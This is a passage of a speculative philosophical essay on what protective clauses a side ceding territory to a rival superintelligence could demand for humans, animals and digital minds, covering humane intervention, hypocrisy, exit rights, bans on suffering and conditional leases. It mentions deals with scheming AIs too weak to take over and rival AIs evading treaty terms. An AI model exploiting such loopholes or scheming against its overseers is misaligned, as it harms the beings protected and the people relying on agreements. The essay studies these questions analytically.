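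## Do animals and digital minds have the same claim to protection as humans?

International law on mass atrocities protects human populations. If the ceding side reserves the right to act whenever the rival tortures or enslaves "beings" in its territory, and means pigs and computer programs as well as people, the ceding side needs an argument for going further than the law. Cochrane and Cooke (2016) give one for animals in *‘Humane Intervention’*. They conclude that using military force against a state to protect the basic rights of animals, which they call humane intervention, is justifiable in principle but that nobody could justify it today.

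### Humane intervention

Cochrane and Cooke build on the political philosopher Simon Caney's defense of humanitarian intervention, which has four premises: that intervention can work, that individuals have rights, that outsiders have duties to protect those rights, and that states may rule only if they respect them. Caney had only humans in mind, but Cochrane and Cooke try to show that every premise is just as plausible for animals.

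The claim that intervention can work requires only that some intervention could succeed. Cochrane and Cooke point to Sea Shepherd, a conservation group that has stopped some whaling by boarding ships, sabotaging them in harbour and obstructing them at sea. If a private group can do this, states presumably could too.

Cochrane and Cooke adopt the view that a being has a right when one of its interests is strong enough to impose duties on others. Every sentient being has an interest in not suffering, and most states already have cruelty laws that impose duties for that reason. Many animals also have an interest in staying alive, because they can look forward to things, such as a meal about to arrive, and because more good experiences would make their lives better. But their right to life is usually weaker than that of people, who have long-term plans and a closer psychological connection to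 their future selves. So Cochrane and Cooke think animals and humans have equal worth but not equal claims.

Rights also require states to do more than refrain from abuse. To protect people from torture, a state has to train its police, pay for oversight and stop those who break the rules. This duty falls first on the victim's own state and passes to outsiders if that state fails, as under the responsibility to protect doctrine. Cochrane and Cooke see no non-arbitrary reason to limit this duty to one species.

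The last premise, about the right to rule, is easy to extend beyond humans if governments matter only because they protect individuals. It is harder to extend if authority comes from consent, as Luban holds, because a cow can't consent to a government. Cochrane and Cooke reply that hardly any citizen has explicitly consented either, so philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Such a hypothetical contract can cover beings who couldn't have helped write it. John Rawls extended his to infants and people with severe mental disabilities, on the grounds that their incapacity is a matter of luck, and some animal rights theorists answer that being born a pig is also a matter of luck. The comparison is a little odd, but the argument can probably do without it, because most people who condemn cruelty to an infant don't base their objection on a contract.

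Caney also sets five conditions for any particular intervention: a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, serious consideration of milder measures, proportionate use of force and approval by a legitimate authority. Cochrane and Cooke conclude that there is just cause to intervene in every country. They cite a 2014 figure of more than nine billion land animals killed for food each year in the United States alone.

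Proportionality is a much bigger obstacle, because force puts human lives at risk and humans usually have the stronger right to life. Cochrane and Cooke think force might still be proportionate if the animals were close to being persons, like the dolphins that hunters kill every year at Taiji in Japan, or if the force shut down industrial slaughter and killed very few people. They don't say how many animals would outweigh one person. Suppose sparing an animal on a factory farm counts one ten-thousandth as much as saving a human life. Sparing nine billion animals would then count as much as saving 900,000 people, which might justify a small war but not a very large one.

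War harms animals too. In *Animals and the ethics of war*, Milburn and Van Goozen (2023) report that the elephant population of Gorongosa National Park fell by 90 percent during Mozambique's civil war. In *Counting animals in war* (2021), they propose considering such harm when judging whether military action is necessary and proportionate. A war between superintelligences could kill most of the animals on Earth along with the people, so concern for animals can be a reason to accept a settlement as well as to refuse one.

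Cochrane and Cooke think that nobody can currently meet the condition of legitimate authority. No international institution is responsible for protecting animals' rights, and no state could take on that role, because every state violates those rights on a massive scale. States have imperfect records on human rights too, but many avoid violating basic human rights on that scale. Cochrane and Cooke see small signs of change, such as the constitutional recognition of animals in Germany, Switzerland, India and Brazil.

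### Can the ceding side ask for what it does not do at home?

The ceding side faces the same charge. If people are still slaughtering tens of billions of animals a year when the negotiations begin, the rival might ask why it should treat its workers better than humans treat chickens.

Part of the answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that a seller needs no special moral authority to attach a protective clause to a sale. Cochrane and Cooke's condition of legitimate authority applies to force against a state that hasn't agreed to anything. If the rival accepts the clause, it owes the ceding side what it promised, whatever happens on human farms. Hypocrisy would matter more if the ceding side later used force over something the rival had never promised.

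The charge of hypocrisy might still have moral weight. In *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, Nili discusses democracies that impose sanctions on autocracies and asks why a country's own failings should weaken its duty to respond to wrongs elsewhere. A country with serious racial injustice does not obviously have less reason to limit its ties with a racist regime. Nili thinks hypocrisy can count against an otherwise required policy but cannot rule it out completely, and he compares three explanations of what is wrong with hypocrisy.

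Matt King argues that hypocrites attend to the wrong things and should fix their own faults first. Cochrane and Cooke similarly say that states should usually prioritise reform at home, because they understand their own abuses better and because interventions abroad are costly and destabilising. Nili objects that governments can do both, since different officials work on different problems. A superintelligence could also negotiate a treaty and reform farming at the same time. The advice to start at home also assumes that the foreign problem can wait. The ceding side can close its own farms in any year, but it may have only one chance to negotiate terms with the rival before the border becomes permanent.

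Other philosophers think hypocrites wrongly claim superiority by exempting themselves from a standard they apply to others. Cécile Fabre argues on these grounds that American governments lack the standing to condemn Cuba's human rights record while their own penal system discriminates against Black Americans, even though she considers Cuba's abuses worse. Nili replies that a judge need not claim to be superior to a defendant, and may only be denying that the defendant is above the law. Still, Fabre's objection seems fair if the ceding side wants a clause that binds only the rival. The ceding side could answer by offering to accept the same rule, which would mean giving up factory farming in exchange for preventing something similar, and possibly much larger, across the border. The two sides might be tempted to trade exemptions instead, so that humans kept their farms and the rival kept its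 suffering workers, but this would be a terrible trade if the rival went on to create trillions of such workers.

Nili's own explanation is that we suspect hypocrites of using a moral concern as a pretext, and they can't remove the suspicion just by admitting their faults. A rival would have practical reasons to suspect this, because a clause about suffering could give the ceding side an excuse to inspect the rival's datacentres, slow its industry or start a war later. A ceding side that had already made real sacrifices for animals would be easier to believe. This seems to me the most useful version of the hypocrisy charge, because it suggests what the ceding side could do about it.

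These accounts contain little about the victims. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* argues that charges of hypocrisy put the powerful state and its consistency at the centre of moral concern. A pig in ceded territory has done nothing to forfeit protection, and it gains nothing if the ceding side stays consistent by abandoning it. Project Syndicate's *Hypocrisy and War*, published during the 2011 intervention in Libya, suggests that those who can't meet all their obligations should still do what they can.

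A superintelligence that shares human values may also share the human attitude to animals. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* examines Yudkowsky's proposal to build a superintelligence that does what humans would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Such a system would consider animals only as far as those wiser humans did. Moret compares this to a system that follows only men's wishes. Men might, after enough reflection, give women's interests equal weight, but relying on that would be reckless, and humanity's treatment of animals gives even less reason for confidence. Moret fears that such a superintelligence might spread wild animals to other planets because people find nature beautiful, or run simulations full of suffering for research. If so, giving the ceding side a larger share of space would not necessarily be better for animals.

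The human inhabitants of ceded territory might be the worst violators of animals' rights there. If a settlement guaranteed them self-government, their factory farms could stay open. Protecting the animals might require the rival to close those farms, and the ceding side would then be asking a machine with no concern for people to restrict what they eat.

### Extending the argument to digital minds

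Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. If that is right, most of Cochrane and Cooke's argument also applies to digital minds. A digital mind that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and it may fit the idea of a contract better than a cow does because it might be able to understand a contract.

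Digital minds could be harder to protect, though. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and torment a mind entirely inside a computer, without any outward sign. They think society may need something like child protection services for private hardware. Bombing the hardware would kill the minds running on it.

Equal status does not always mean equal treatment, since digital minds may need different things from humans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds comparable to certain animals should have the protections those animals ought to have, which are greater than what farmed animals get now. They also observe that current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if used on humans, because they involve frequent deletion and replacement, no informed consent and no provision for release. Nobody knows whether this wrongs today's systems. But the ceding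 side's own superintelligence would probably have been trained in a similar way, which gives the rival another reason to accuse that side of hypocrisy.

### Stronger experiences and larger numbers

Some digital minds might have stronger claims than any human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, and "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than a human. Super-patients are the more controversial idea, because many people think nothing can have a higher moral status than a person.

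Shulman and Bostrom use evolution to argue that digital minds could have more intense experiences than humans. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. Natural selection would therefore favor making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a digital mind could make its pleasures as intense as its pains, and might also produce bliss or misery beyond anything a human brain can feel. A protective clause based only on the number of suffering minds would leave out how much each one suffers.

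The interests of humans and digital minds need not conflict much. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving digital super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would consider this nearly perfect, and ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Shulman and Bostrom add that humanity can thrive without creating extremely bad lives, so any compromise should ban creating them. A rival that relied on pain to control its workers might give up more by accepting such a ban.

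Copying could matter even more than intensity. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that a faster computer packs more experience into the same time. On this view, a million copies of a suffering mind, each running a thousand times faster than a human brain, would go through about 2.7 million years of suffering in a day. Anyone who denies that an exact repetition adds anything must accept that tormenting the same mind a billion times in exactly the same way is no worse than doing it once.

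Large digital populations may not be far off. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computers capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible and a 20 percent chance that someone would create one by 2030. The experts expected that within five years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most doubted that minds with far more capacity for welfare than a human would account for much of that total in the first decade. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. But Shiller counts AIs with outward traits such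 as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything.

It is unclear what counts as one digital mind. If one model on one cluster of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds, since each person deals with a separate one, but someone else might count one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts the question of which entity in a language model could have moral status before the question of how to treat it. If a settlement set limits per mind, the rival would have a reason to choose whichever way of counting suited it.

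Large numbers of digital minds create the most trouble when each mind has a claim to a share of something. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that one vote per AI would give most power to the AIs that copied themselves fastest. A rival could likewise fill its territory with copies and demand more space on their behalf. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, since humans would probably accept limits on reproduction if they could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

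The rival can respect a right not to suffer for any number of minds by not building them to suffer. A right to continued life would take more resources, since the rival would have to keep every copy running. For today's AIs, Bostrom and Shulman suggest instead storing enough information to revive them later, perhaps at around 0.1 percent of the cost of running them.

### When nobody knows whether a mind can suffer

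Cochrane and Cooke can assume that many animals are sentient, but there is no agreement on whether any AI is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) warns that this uncertainty may be permanent.

One response is to multiply the possible harm by the chance that it is real. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) applies this to detailed emulations of human brains, and argues that even a 1 percent chance that they have moral interests makes the expected harm of mistreating them enormous. But if all the minds in a territory share a design, probably either all of them can suffer or none can. At 1 percent, there would then be a 99 percent chance that the ceding side's concessions to protect them would protect nobody. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth emphasises the downsides of such mistakes, including wasted resources and weaker control over AI. In a settlement, winning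 concessions for machines that feel nothing could mean winning fewer for people and animals that can suffer.

Another response is to take precautions once the chance of sentience is high enough. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes how this idea spread from environmental policy to animal welfare, where it informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would take proportionate precautions whenever it would be irresponsible to ignore the chance of sentience. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that estimates for AI are too rough to show whether a system meets such a threshold. Refusing to build any AI that might be conscious doesn't solve the problem, because people also disagree about which systems might be conscious.

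McClelland proposes asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, rather than whether it is conscious. Sharks lack the cells they would need to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI without states that would feel good or bad cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland would avoid building AIs that have such states. He thinks it is hard to find out which AIs have them, but that ordinary research can make progress on this, which it can't on consciousness itself. He accepts that the policy could require us to give up a lot if advanced AI turns out to need these states.

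McClelland doesn't discuss a settlement, but this idea might help in one, because the two sides could agree to forbid states that work like pain without agreeing about consciousness. The ceding side could also ask for less than McClelland does and forbid only states that would feel bad, which would allow minds motivated by differences between pleasures. But if pain-like states are the most efficient way to control workers, the rival would resist the ban hardest in the cases where workers most needed it.

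Some philosophers doubt that sentience is what matters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could in principle have moral standing without our settling whether they are sentient, and cites Ladak's view that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough. But most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a computer could have welfare without subjective experience. If Ladak is right, the rival's own claim to consideration is stronger, and a clause that forbade only suffering would let the rival enslave minds that wanted to be free but felt nothing. Suffering still seems the best thing to forbid if the ceding side can get only one term, because it is bad according to far more moral views.

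### If the settlement protects only humans

A rival could fully comply with a settlement that protected only humans while running a trillion digital minds in misery. In both of the AI Futures Project's settlements, humans keep Earth and the rivals take distant space, so a clause that protected only humans might protect nobody in the territory the rivals take.

The two sides would also have to decide who counts as human. The rival might hold brain scans of dead people, or breed creatures descended from humans but very different from them. It could persuade people to move their minds onto computers and then claim it no longer owed them anything. Under Bostrom and Shulman's principles, a faithful emulation of a person would have the same moral status as that person, so excluding it because it runs on a computer would be unjustified discrimination.

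Moret's comparison with a system built only for men also applies here. If a treaty protected only the men in a ceded province, we would say the negotiators had abandoned the women, even if the text never mentioned them. Still, silence is less bad than express permission, which might make the ceding side a co-principal in the mistreatment. If negotiators raised the subject and then dropped it to get a signature, the rival could reasonably infer that the ceding side had conceded the point.

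There could be good reasons to sign anyway. If the rival would rather fight than accept limits on how it builds its workers, insisting on those limits could leave humans unprotected and start a war that killed the animals too. It can also be right to save humans first when there isn't room for everyone. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, as Milburn and Van Goozen recount, the founder of an animal shelter took about 150 dogs and cats to Britain, while his staff and their families stayed behind. If the animals filled places that people could have used, Cochrane and Cooke's view implies that the people had the stronger claim.

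Forbidding a rival to create suffering minds takes no places away from humans, so the ceding side should at least ask for that ban before accepting protection for humans alone.

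## What could the terms forbid or guarantee?

A ban on creating suffering minds would not protect the people and animals already in the territory. The ceding side could also move inhabitants out before the handover, guarantee them a lasting right to leave, forbid the rival to create any sentient minds, ban severe suffering in any being, or set minimum standards of welfare. Or it could keep ownership of the territory and lease it to the rival. If the rival kept to the wording, these clauses would protect the four groups as follows.

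| Clause | Humans | Animals | Digital minds at signing | Minds created later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation before the handover | Those willing to go | A few | Most | None |
| Lasting right to leave | Those able to go | Almost none | Some | Very few |
| Ban on creating sentient minds | None | None | None | All, by preventing them |
| Ban on severe suffering | All, but not from painless killing | All, but not from painless killing | All, but not from deletion | All, but not from deletion |
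| Minimum welfare standards | All | All, if the standards fit them | All, if the standards fit them | All, if the standards fit them |
| Conditional tenancy | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease |

### Moving everyone out first

Evacuation depends least on the rival's good faith, because the ceding side can finish it before ceding any territory. But moving a million people a day out of a country of 1.4 billion would take almost four years, and the rival would have to agree to wait.

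Some people would refuse to go. In 2008, Texas authorities removed more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced underage marriage, child abuse and rape, and some of the sect's women did not want the rescue. If the ceding side took only volunteers, it would leave behind the people who trusted the rival most, along with their children, but forcing everyone to leave would break up communities that had done nothing wrong.

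Most farmed animals live less than a few years, so the ceding side could nearly empty the farms by stopping breeding well before the handover. It could do much less for wild animals. Digital minds are easy to move, but any backup that remains on a ceded disk could also be a mind.

The rival could get around an evacuation by recreating the people who had left. The victorious AIs in one ending of *AI 2027* keep brain scans of the dead, and a superintelligence might make a passable copy of someone from years of messages, video and medical records. An evacuation clause would have to cover people's data as well as the people themselves, and forbid the rival to recreate anyone without their consent.

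After a complete evacuation, the handover would still be a gift of empty land and hardware, and the rival could fill the territory with new minds. Such minds were by far the largest source of blame in the earlier comparison of handovers, recognition and gifts.

### Could the inhabitants leave later?

A lasting right to leave would help people who changed their minds, and children who had no say when their parents stayed. Political philosophers have long debated a similar right for people in religious and cultural minorities whose customs harm some of their members. Bhikhu Parekh describes several liberal positions in Boston Review. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray would leave a community alone as long as it met basic conditions, such as not practising murder or inciting hatred of outsiders. Chandran Kukathas adds that it must let dissenters leave. Will Kymlicka goes further and asks communities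 to respect basic liberties and equality between the sexes among their members.

Kukathas argues that a group's authority over its members rests on their willingness to stay. If they are free to leave and don't, he thinks outsiders should not reform the group, however illiberal it is. On this view, the only protective clause a settlement needed might be one guaranteeing an open border.

Susan Moller Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. Girls in a patriarchal group may get less schooling than boys, marry young on terms that make divorce difficult, and grow up believing they ought to obey. A formal right to leave is of little use to them, so Okin asks whether they could realistically leave. She also thinks people who can't credibly threaten to leave have less influence over how the group treats them.

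Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the scope of a right of exit depends on the group, the society the person would enter and the person's own status. But he has long held that someone can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He quotes an 1899 letter in which Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, wrote that only her love for her parents kept her from breaking with the old traditions. The letter gives some support to both philosophers. No state could have freed Kartini from that love, or should have tried, so it would be strange to call her a prisoner. But she knew what she wanted and how to get it, and still felt unable to leave.

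Okin's argument is stronger in ceded territory than in the communities she wrote about, because the rival could control every obstacle she lists. It could decide what children learned about the outside world, what their parents owned and whether the trains ran. Kukathas's groups live inside a larger society with its own police and schools, whereas people in ceded territory would have to cross a border to reach such a society.

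The ceding side could ask for terms that make the right to leave easier to use. In Archipelago, the writer Scott Alexander's imagined world of voluntary communities, every child must take a class from an outside official, who describes the other communities and explains where to go to ask to leave. A commenter quotes this idea in response to *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a plan for giving every person a private utopia. A settlement could require the same class, along with free transport, guaranteed admission on the other side and no punishment for relatives who stay. These terms would bring the ceding side's agents into the territory, and the rival might object to the agents more than to the departures.

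How the rival would evade a right to leave depends on whether it wants inhabitants. An indifferent rival that wanted the farmland might prefer that people leave. It could make their lives unbearable while citing the open border as proof that it was honoring the terms, and the right to leave would then amount to expulsion. Threatening to leave would also give people no influence over such a ruler.

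A rival with roughly human values might want subjects and try to keep them. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers a future of many separate societies and describes how some could become impossible to escape. AI could screen all information entering a state, or the state could manufacture members whose values already matched its own, so that they never wanted to leave even if the border stayed open.

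People can also try to change a community from within, which social scientists call voice. *Group rights, gender justice, and women's self-help groups*, by Kabeer, Narain and colleagues, considers exit, voice and loyalty among women in an indigenous community in India. Villagers have some influence over each other because they need each other's cooperation. A rival with enough robots would not need anyone's cooperation, so people in its territory would probably have to rely on exit more than those women do.

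Most animals could not use a right to leave. A bird might fly across the border, but it would not know that it was escaping, and a pig in a shed could not reach it. A human guardian could apply to leave on the pig's behalf, but only if the guardian had access to the shed.

A digital worker might be unable to ask to emigrate because it has no connection to the outside world and no concept of leaving, or because it runs for only three seconds. Guaranteeing admission to those that could ask would let the rival attack the ceding side. The rival could make a trillion copies of a mind that wanted to emigrate and send them all to the border, where they would need hardware and energy. The ceding side would have to cap admissions, and a cap low enough to protect it would exclude nearly everyone.

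### Forbidding the rival to create sentient minds

If most of the expected suffering would occur in minds the rival creates later, the ceding side could ask it not to create any. Nobody would then have to judge how well such minds were living. But this ban would also prevent good lives. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) raises this objection with the example of a lonely man who fills a volcano lair with companions designed to enjoy living with him. If a rule forbade him to make them, he would be alone playing video games, and lives the companions would have enjoyed would never happen, which a utilitarian would count as a loss.

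A ban on creating sentient beings would also stop the rival from copying itself, if it is sentient, and it would probably reject a settlement that stopped it from growing. The ceding side would then have to exempt copies, which would let the rival build its workers as modified copies of itself. Limiting the exemption to exact copies would prevent this, but a rival that expected to improve over thousands of years would probably reject that too. Human births in the territory would also need an exemption, and the rival might use it to breed humans into something more useful.

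A narrower ban would let the rival continue a practice only if its victims were not sentient. In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines such an offer to the Babyeaters, aliens who eat their own conscious children. The offer comes from the Superhappies, a more advanced species who feel other beings' pain and want to end it everywhere. They would let the Babyeaters keep eating their young, but only before the young became sentient, and would alter the Babyeaters' life cycle to make this possible. The children could still flee, scream and make simple spoken objections, but their brains would not develop self-awareness until after the hunt.

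The Superhappies think that anyone who demands a change should also make a concession. Under their proposal, they and the humans would bear extra infants and eat most of them shortly before sentience, so that the universe would contain more of what the Babyeaters value. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and in return the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans liked. The Babyeaters refuse, as the Superhappies had expected. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and prepare to impose the change by force.

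Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct, not as a forecast, but it is a good example of what a rival might lose under a narrow ban. A rival that cares only about what its workers do loses little by using workers that feel nothing. The Babyeaters refused even though the hunts would have looked the same to them, which suggests that they cared about more than appearances. Appearances would not help an inspector either, because an inspector would hear screaming whether or not those being hunted felt anything.

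### Forbidding severe suffering

A ban on severe suffering would cover all four groups and would leave the rival free to create minds that lived well. LessWrong users have argued over such a ban for digital minds on private computers. One predicted that if computing power became cheap and nobody regulated it, some owners would use it for torture. The same user complained that libertarian plans like the Elysium Proposal amount to telling everyone else, "Hell on my property is none of your business!"

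That user first guessed that a small computing cluster could run 10^15 human-years of experience every second, then cut the estimate by 18 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is at most a thousandth of a human-year per second for a football field of solar panels, or about 31,500 minds running at human speed. A quarter of a million such fields, which would fit inside Luxembourg, could run as many minds as there are people alive.

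Another user replied that any plan for dividing the future should allow a ban on extreme torture, including the torture of digital minds, but doubted that private sadists would cause more than a small fraction of future suffering. That doubt seems right for a settlement with an indifferent rival, where the danger is a trillion workers kept in distress because distress makes them work. A ban that mentioned only torture might not cover them.

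In Roko's Elysium Proposal, an AI advocate builds each person's private utopia, but everyone must follow some basic rules. One forbids unwanted torture even if the torturer enjoys it, and others stop people from using their utopias as weapons. Thomas Cederborg, a commenter, adds a rule that every new mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation, assumes that all the rules are perfectly enforced, and still finds a way around them.

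In Cederborg's example, Bob wishes nobody harm but wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and gladly consents to being created. Nobody tortures OldSteve, but he suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as himself in the relevant sense and would be horrified, but the advocate has not broken a rule.

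Roko suggests that the advocates should have no knowledge of particular people outside their own utopias, then concedes that Bob's advocate could create someone like Steve without having heard of him. He also thinks there is no sharp line between people who unwisely consent to torture and people who really want to be dominated. Cederborg considers it hopeless to patch such gaps one at a time, because an AI that wants to hurt Steve will find gaps that no human would notice. He would rather give Steve some influence over what other people's AIs want to do to him.

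The ceding side has two advantages over Steve. It has a superintelligence of its own to draft the rules, and an indifferent rival does not want to hurt anyone. Such a rival would look for a gap only if using it brought a net saving. But the ceding side has to close every gap before signing, because the rival needs only one and could keep looking for thousands of years.

The example of OldSteve can still help the ceding side word the terms. The rules in the Elysium Proposal depend on what the torturer does and whether the victim agreed, so a rival could evade them by arranging suffering that has no torturer and that every victim agrees to. A ban on anything in the territory suffering beyond a certain level, whatever the cause and whether or not it consented, would cover OldSteve. This would override the wishes of a few people who freely chose a painful life, such as some religious ascetics,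 but the ceding side could exempt adults who were living there before the handover.

A ban on severe suffering also needs a ban on killing, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to kill everyone painlessly. One LessWrong participant proposed a short rule under which nobody may involuntarily torture, kill or control sentient beings, and everything else is allowed. This rule covers killing, but the word "involuntarily" would again exempt OldSteve's creator. The rival could also keep its human subjects permanently sedated, which would involve neither killing nor suffering.

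Read literally, the ban would also cover wild animals, so the rival would have to stop wolves from tearing deer apart and parasites from eating their hosts alive. It might find it easier to make the wild animals infertile and let them die out, which would involve no killing. Some people would welcome this as the end of an immense amount of pain, but most would probably consider it a catastrophe. If the ban also applied to the ceding side, as fairness might require, that side would have to prevent the same suffering among wild animals in its own territory.

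Any threshold also lets the rival cause suffering just below it. Suppose the two sides could measure suffering from 0 to 10 and banned everything above 7. A rival that controlled its workers through pain could run a trillion of them at 6.9. If the clause covered only lasting suffering, the rival could also evade it by deleting each worker after an hour and starting a fresh copy. A lower threshold would prevent more suffering but require the rival to give up more. At zero, the rival would have to build workers that feel no pain.

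### Setting minimum standards

The ceding side could specify what every sentient being in the territory must have, instead of forbidding the worst treatment. For humans, the list might include food, clean air, medical care, company and enough room to live in. Unlike a ban on torture, these guarantees would protect people from the neglect that a rival's factories could cause.

Digital minds may need different things from humans, as Bostrom and Shulman note. A guarantee of eight hours' sleep would not help a mind that never tires, and a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain might wait subjective months for an answer to a complaint. The negotiators would also have to write standards for kinds of mind that did not exist yet.

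They could try to avoid this by requiring good results instead of particular goods. Roko suggests relying mainly on informed consent, perhaps with a limit on the proportion of a being's existence that is miserable. But if the limit were 1 percent, the rival could let a worker suffer for an hour, then leave it mildly content and idle for the next 99. Idle time on cheap hardware might cost less than redesigning the worker. An average over the whole population would be even easier to satisfy, because a billion minds in agony would barely change the average of a trillion.

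The rival could also meet the standards by making minds that are easy to please. This is less clearly an evasion, because if a worker really is happy with almost nothing, the clause has arguably achieved its purpose. The remaining objection is that the worker's life is so empty. If the rival altered humans to be content in captivity, they would have a much stronger complaint, because they would have lost the lives they had before.

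Each additional being in the rival's care would take more resources to look after to the required standards, so a rival that wanted to save resources would prevent births and build fewer minds. Building fewer minds might be a good result, but preventing births could mean that the people in the territory slowly die out in comfort, so they would also need a guarantee that they could have children.

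### Ownership with conditions attached

Under every clause so far, the territory would become the rival's own. The ceding side could instead keep ownership and grant the rival a lease that would end if the rival broke its conditions. The ceding side would then not be recognising the rival as the rightful ruler of anyone living there, which would answer part of Margalit's objection to treaties with cruel regimes.

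Forethought's essay considers limits on how the parties may use the resources they gain from an early deal, such as bans on building weapons or doing what others regard as serious wrongs. It also suggests that such deals could settle only who owns what and leave use undecided. Forethought is mostly thinking of people and states that might decide too much too early, and leaving use out of the deal is one way to avoid that. Ordinary owners don't need an agreement about use because the law still limits what they can do with their property. Buying a farm, for example, doesn't give someone the right to torture people there. Between two superintelligences there may be no such law, so a deal that covers only ownership could leave the rival free to do anything. The ceding side could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that ownership includes no authority over sentient beings.

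Leases can also end. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. It compares this to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent would be. A 20-year term would also fit within Margalit's limit of one generation. But Forethought expects a party that has grown stronger by the renewal date to demand better terms, and both parties may race to become stronger before then. If the rival grew faster, the inhabitants could lose their protection when the lease ran out.

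Forethought also imagines that the parties might let a future AI model void a deal if it judged that the deal had been ill-conceived from the start. In a settlement, they could give such a model a narrower job, such as extending the list of protected beings if scientists later found that some kind of worker could suffer. The rival would be taking on obligations of unknown size and would want something in return for the risk.

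The LessWrong discussion of private computing included a more flexible kind of tenancy, in which large superintelligences would host smaller tenants and set the price of computing power according to how much the host valued what each tenant computed. A tenant could choose activities that the host liked better or move to another host. A ceding side that rented out hardware could similarly charge more for workloads that might involve distress. This could discourage them without requiring proof that anyone was suffering, but a rich enough rival could pay the higher rent and run them anyway.

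The ceding side could also hand over the territory in instalments, giving the rival one group of stars at a time, and each new group only after it had behaved well in the previous one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes something similar for AIs that are misaligned but still too weak to take over. Developers would use a foundation to pay such an AI for its cooperation, and would hold back most of the money until they could check that it had kept the agreement. The AI could then spend the money however it liked, as long as it did no harm.

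In principle, tenancy gives the ceding side more control than any other clause. But a landlord must be able to evict the tenant, and the rival is by definition too strong to defeat without unacceptable losses. Once the rival held all of the territory, it could ignore the lease and keep the territory for good. Leases therefore seem most useful early, while the rival is still waiting to receive something.

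### What would a clause cost?

The rival would want something in return for any clause that made its territory less valuable. Suppose it would have accepted a share *s* of the resources without the clause, and the clause costs it a fraction *c* of what its share is worth. To be no worse off, it now needs

*s* / (1 − *c*).

If the rival's share, *s*, is 50 percent, compensating it with more territory for a clause that makes its share 2 percent less valuable to it would raise that share to about 51 percent. Compensating it for a 10 percent loss would raise its share to about 56 percent, and for a 50 percent loss, to 100 percent. In general, the ceding side cannot compensate the rival for a loss greater than 1 − *s*, so it has the least room to negotiate protections where the rival holds the most territory. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the two rivals take 75 percent of space. Compensating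 them for a 2 percent loss would raise this to about 76.5 percent, while compensating them for a 25 percent loss would leave humanity with nothing in space.

The ceding side should not pay for every clause it can afford. As before, let each unit of territory the rival holds without a clause be as bad as *d* units of its own are good. Suppose the clause has a probability *q* of preventing all of that harm and otherwise prevents none of it. Then buying the clause is worthwhile only if

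*c* < *qd* / (1 + *d*).

When *d* is 1, a clause that is certain to work is worth a territorial concession of up to 50 percent. The limit falls to 25 percent if the clause has an even chance of working, and to 5 percent if it has a 10 percent chance. Above the limit, the ceding side would do better without the clause, because it would be giving the rival more territory in which the suffering would probably happen anyway.

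There are reasons to expect *c* to be small. Redwood Research guesses that most misaligned AIs would have values that have little to do with human values and are seldom directly opposed to them, so satisfying those values would mainly take resources. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how different values might share the cosmos, similarly expects that if parties with different values want different resources, each resource will go to whoever values it most. A rival that wants research results would not particularly mind if its workers felt no pain, and the ceding side does not especially need the results. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 gives up the Chinese government for little in return for the same reason.

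The ceding side might also offer designs instead of territory. If pain is useful to the rival only for controlling workers, the ceding side could invent an equally effective painless method and give it to the rival, which would bring *c* close to zero. The ceding side could lose much less this way than by giving up stars.

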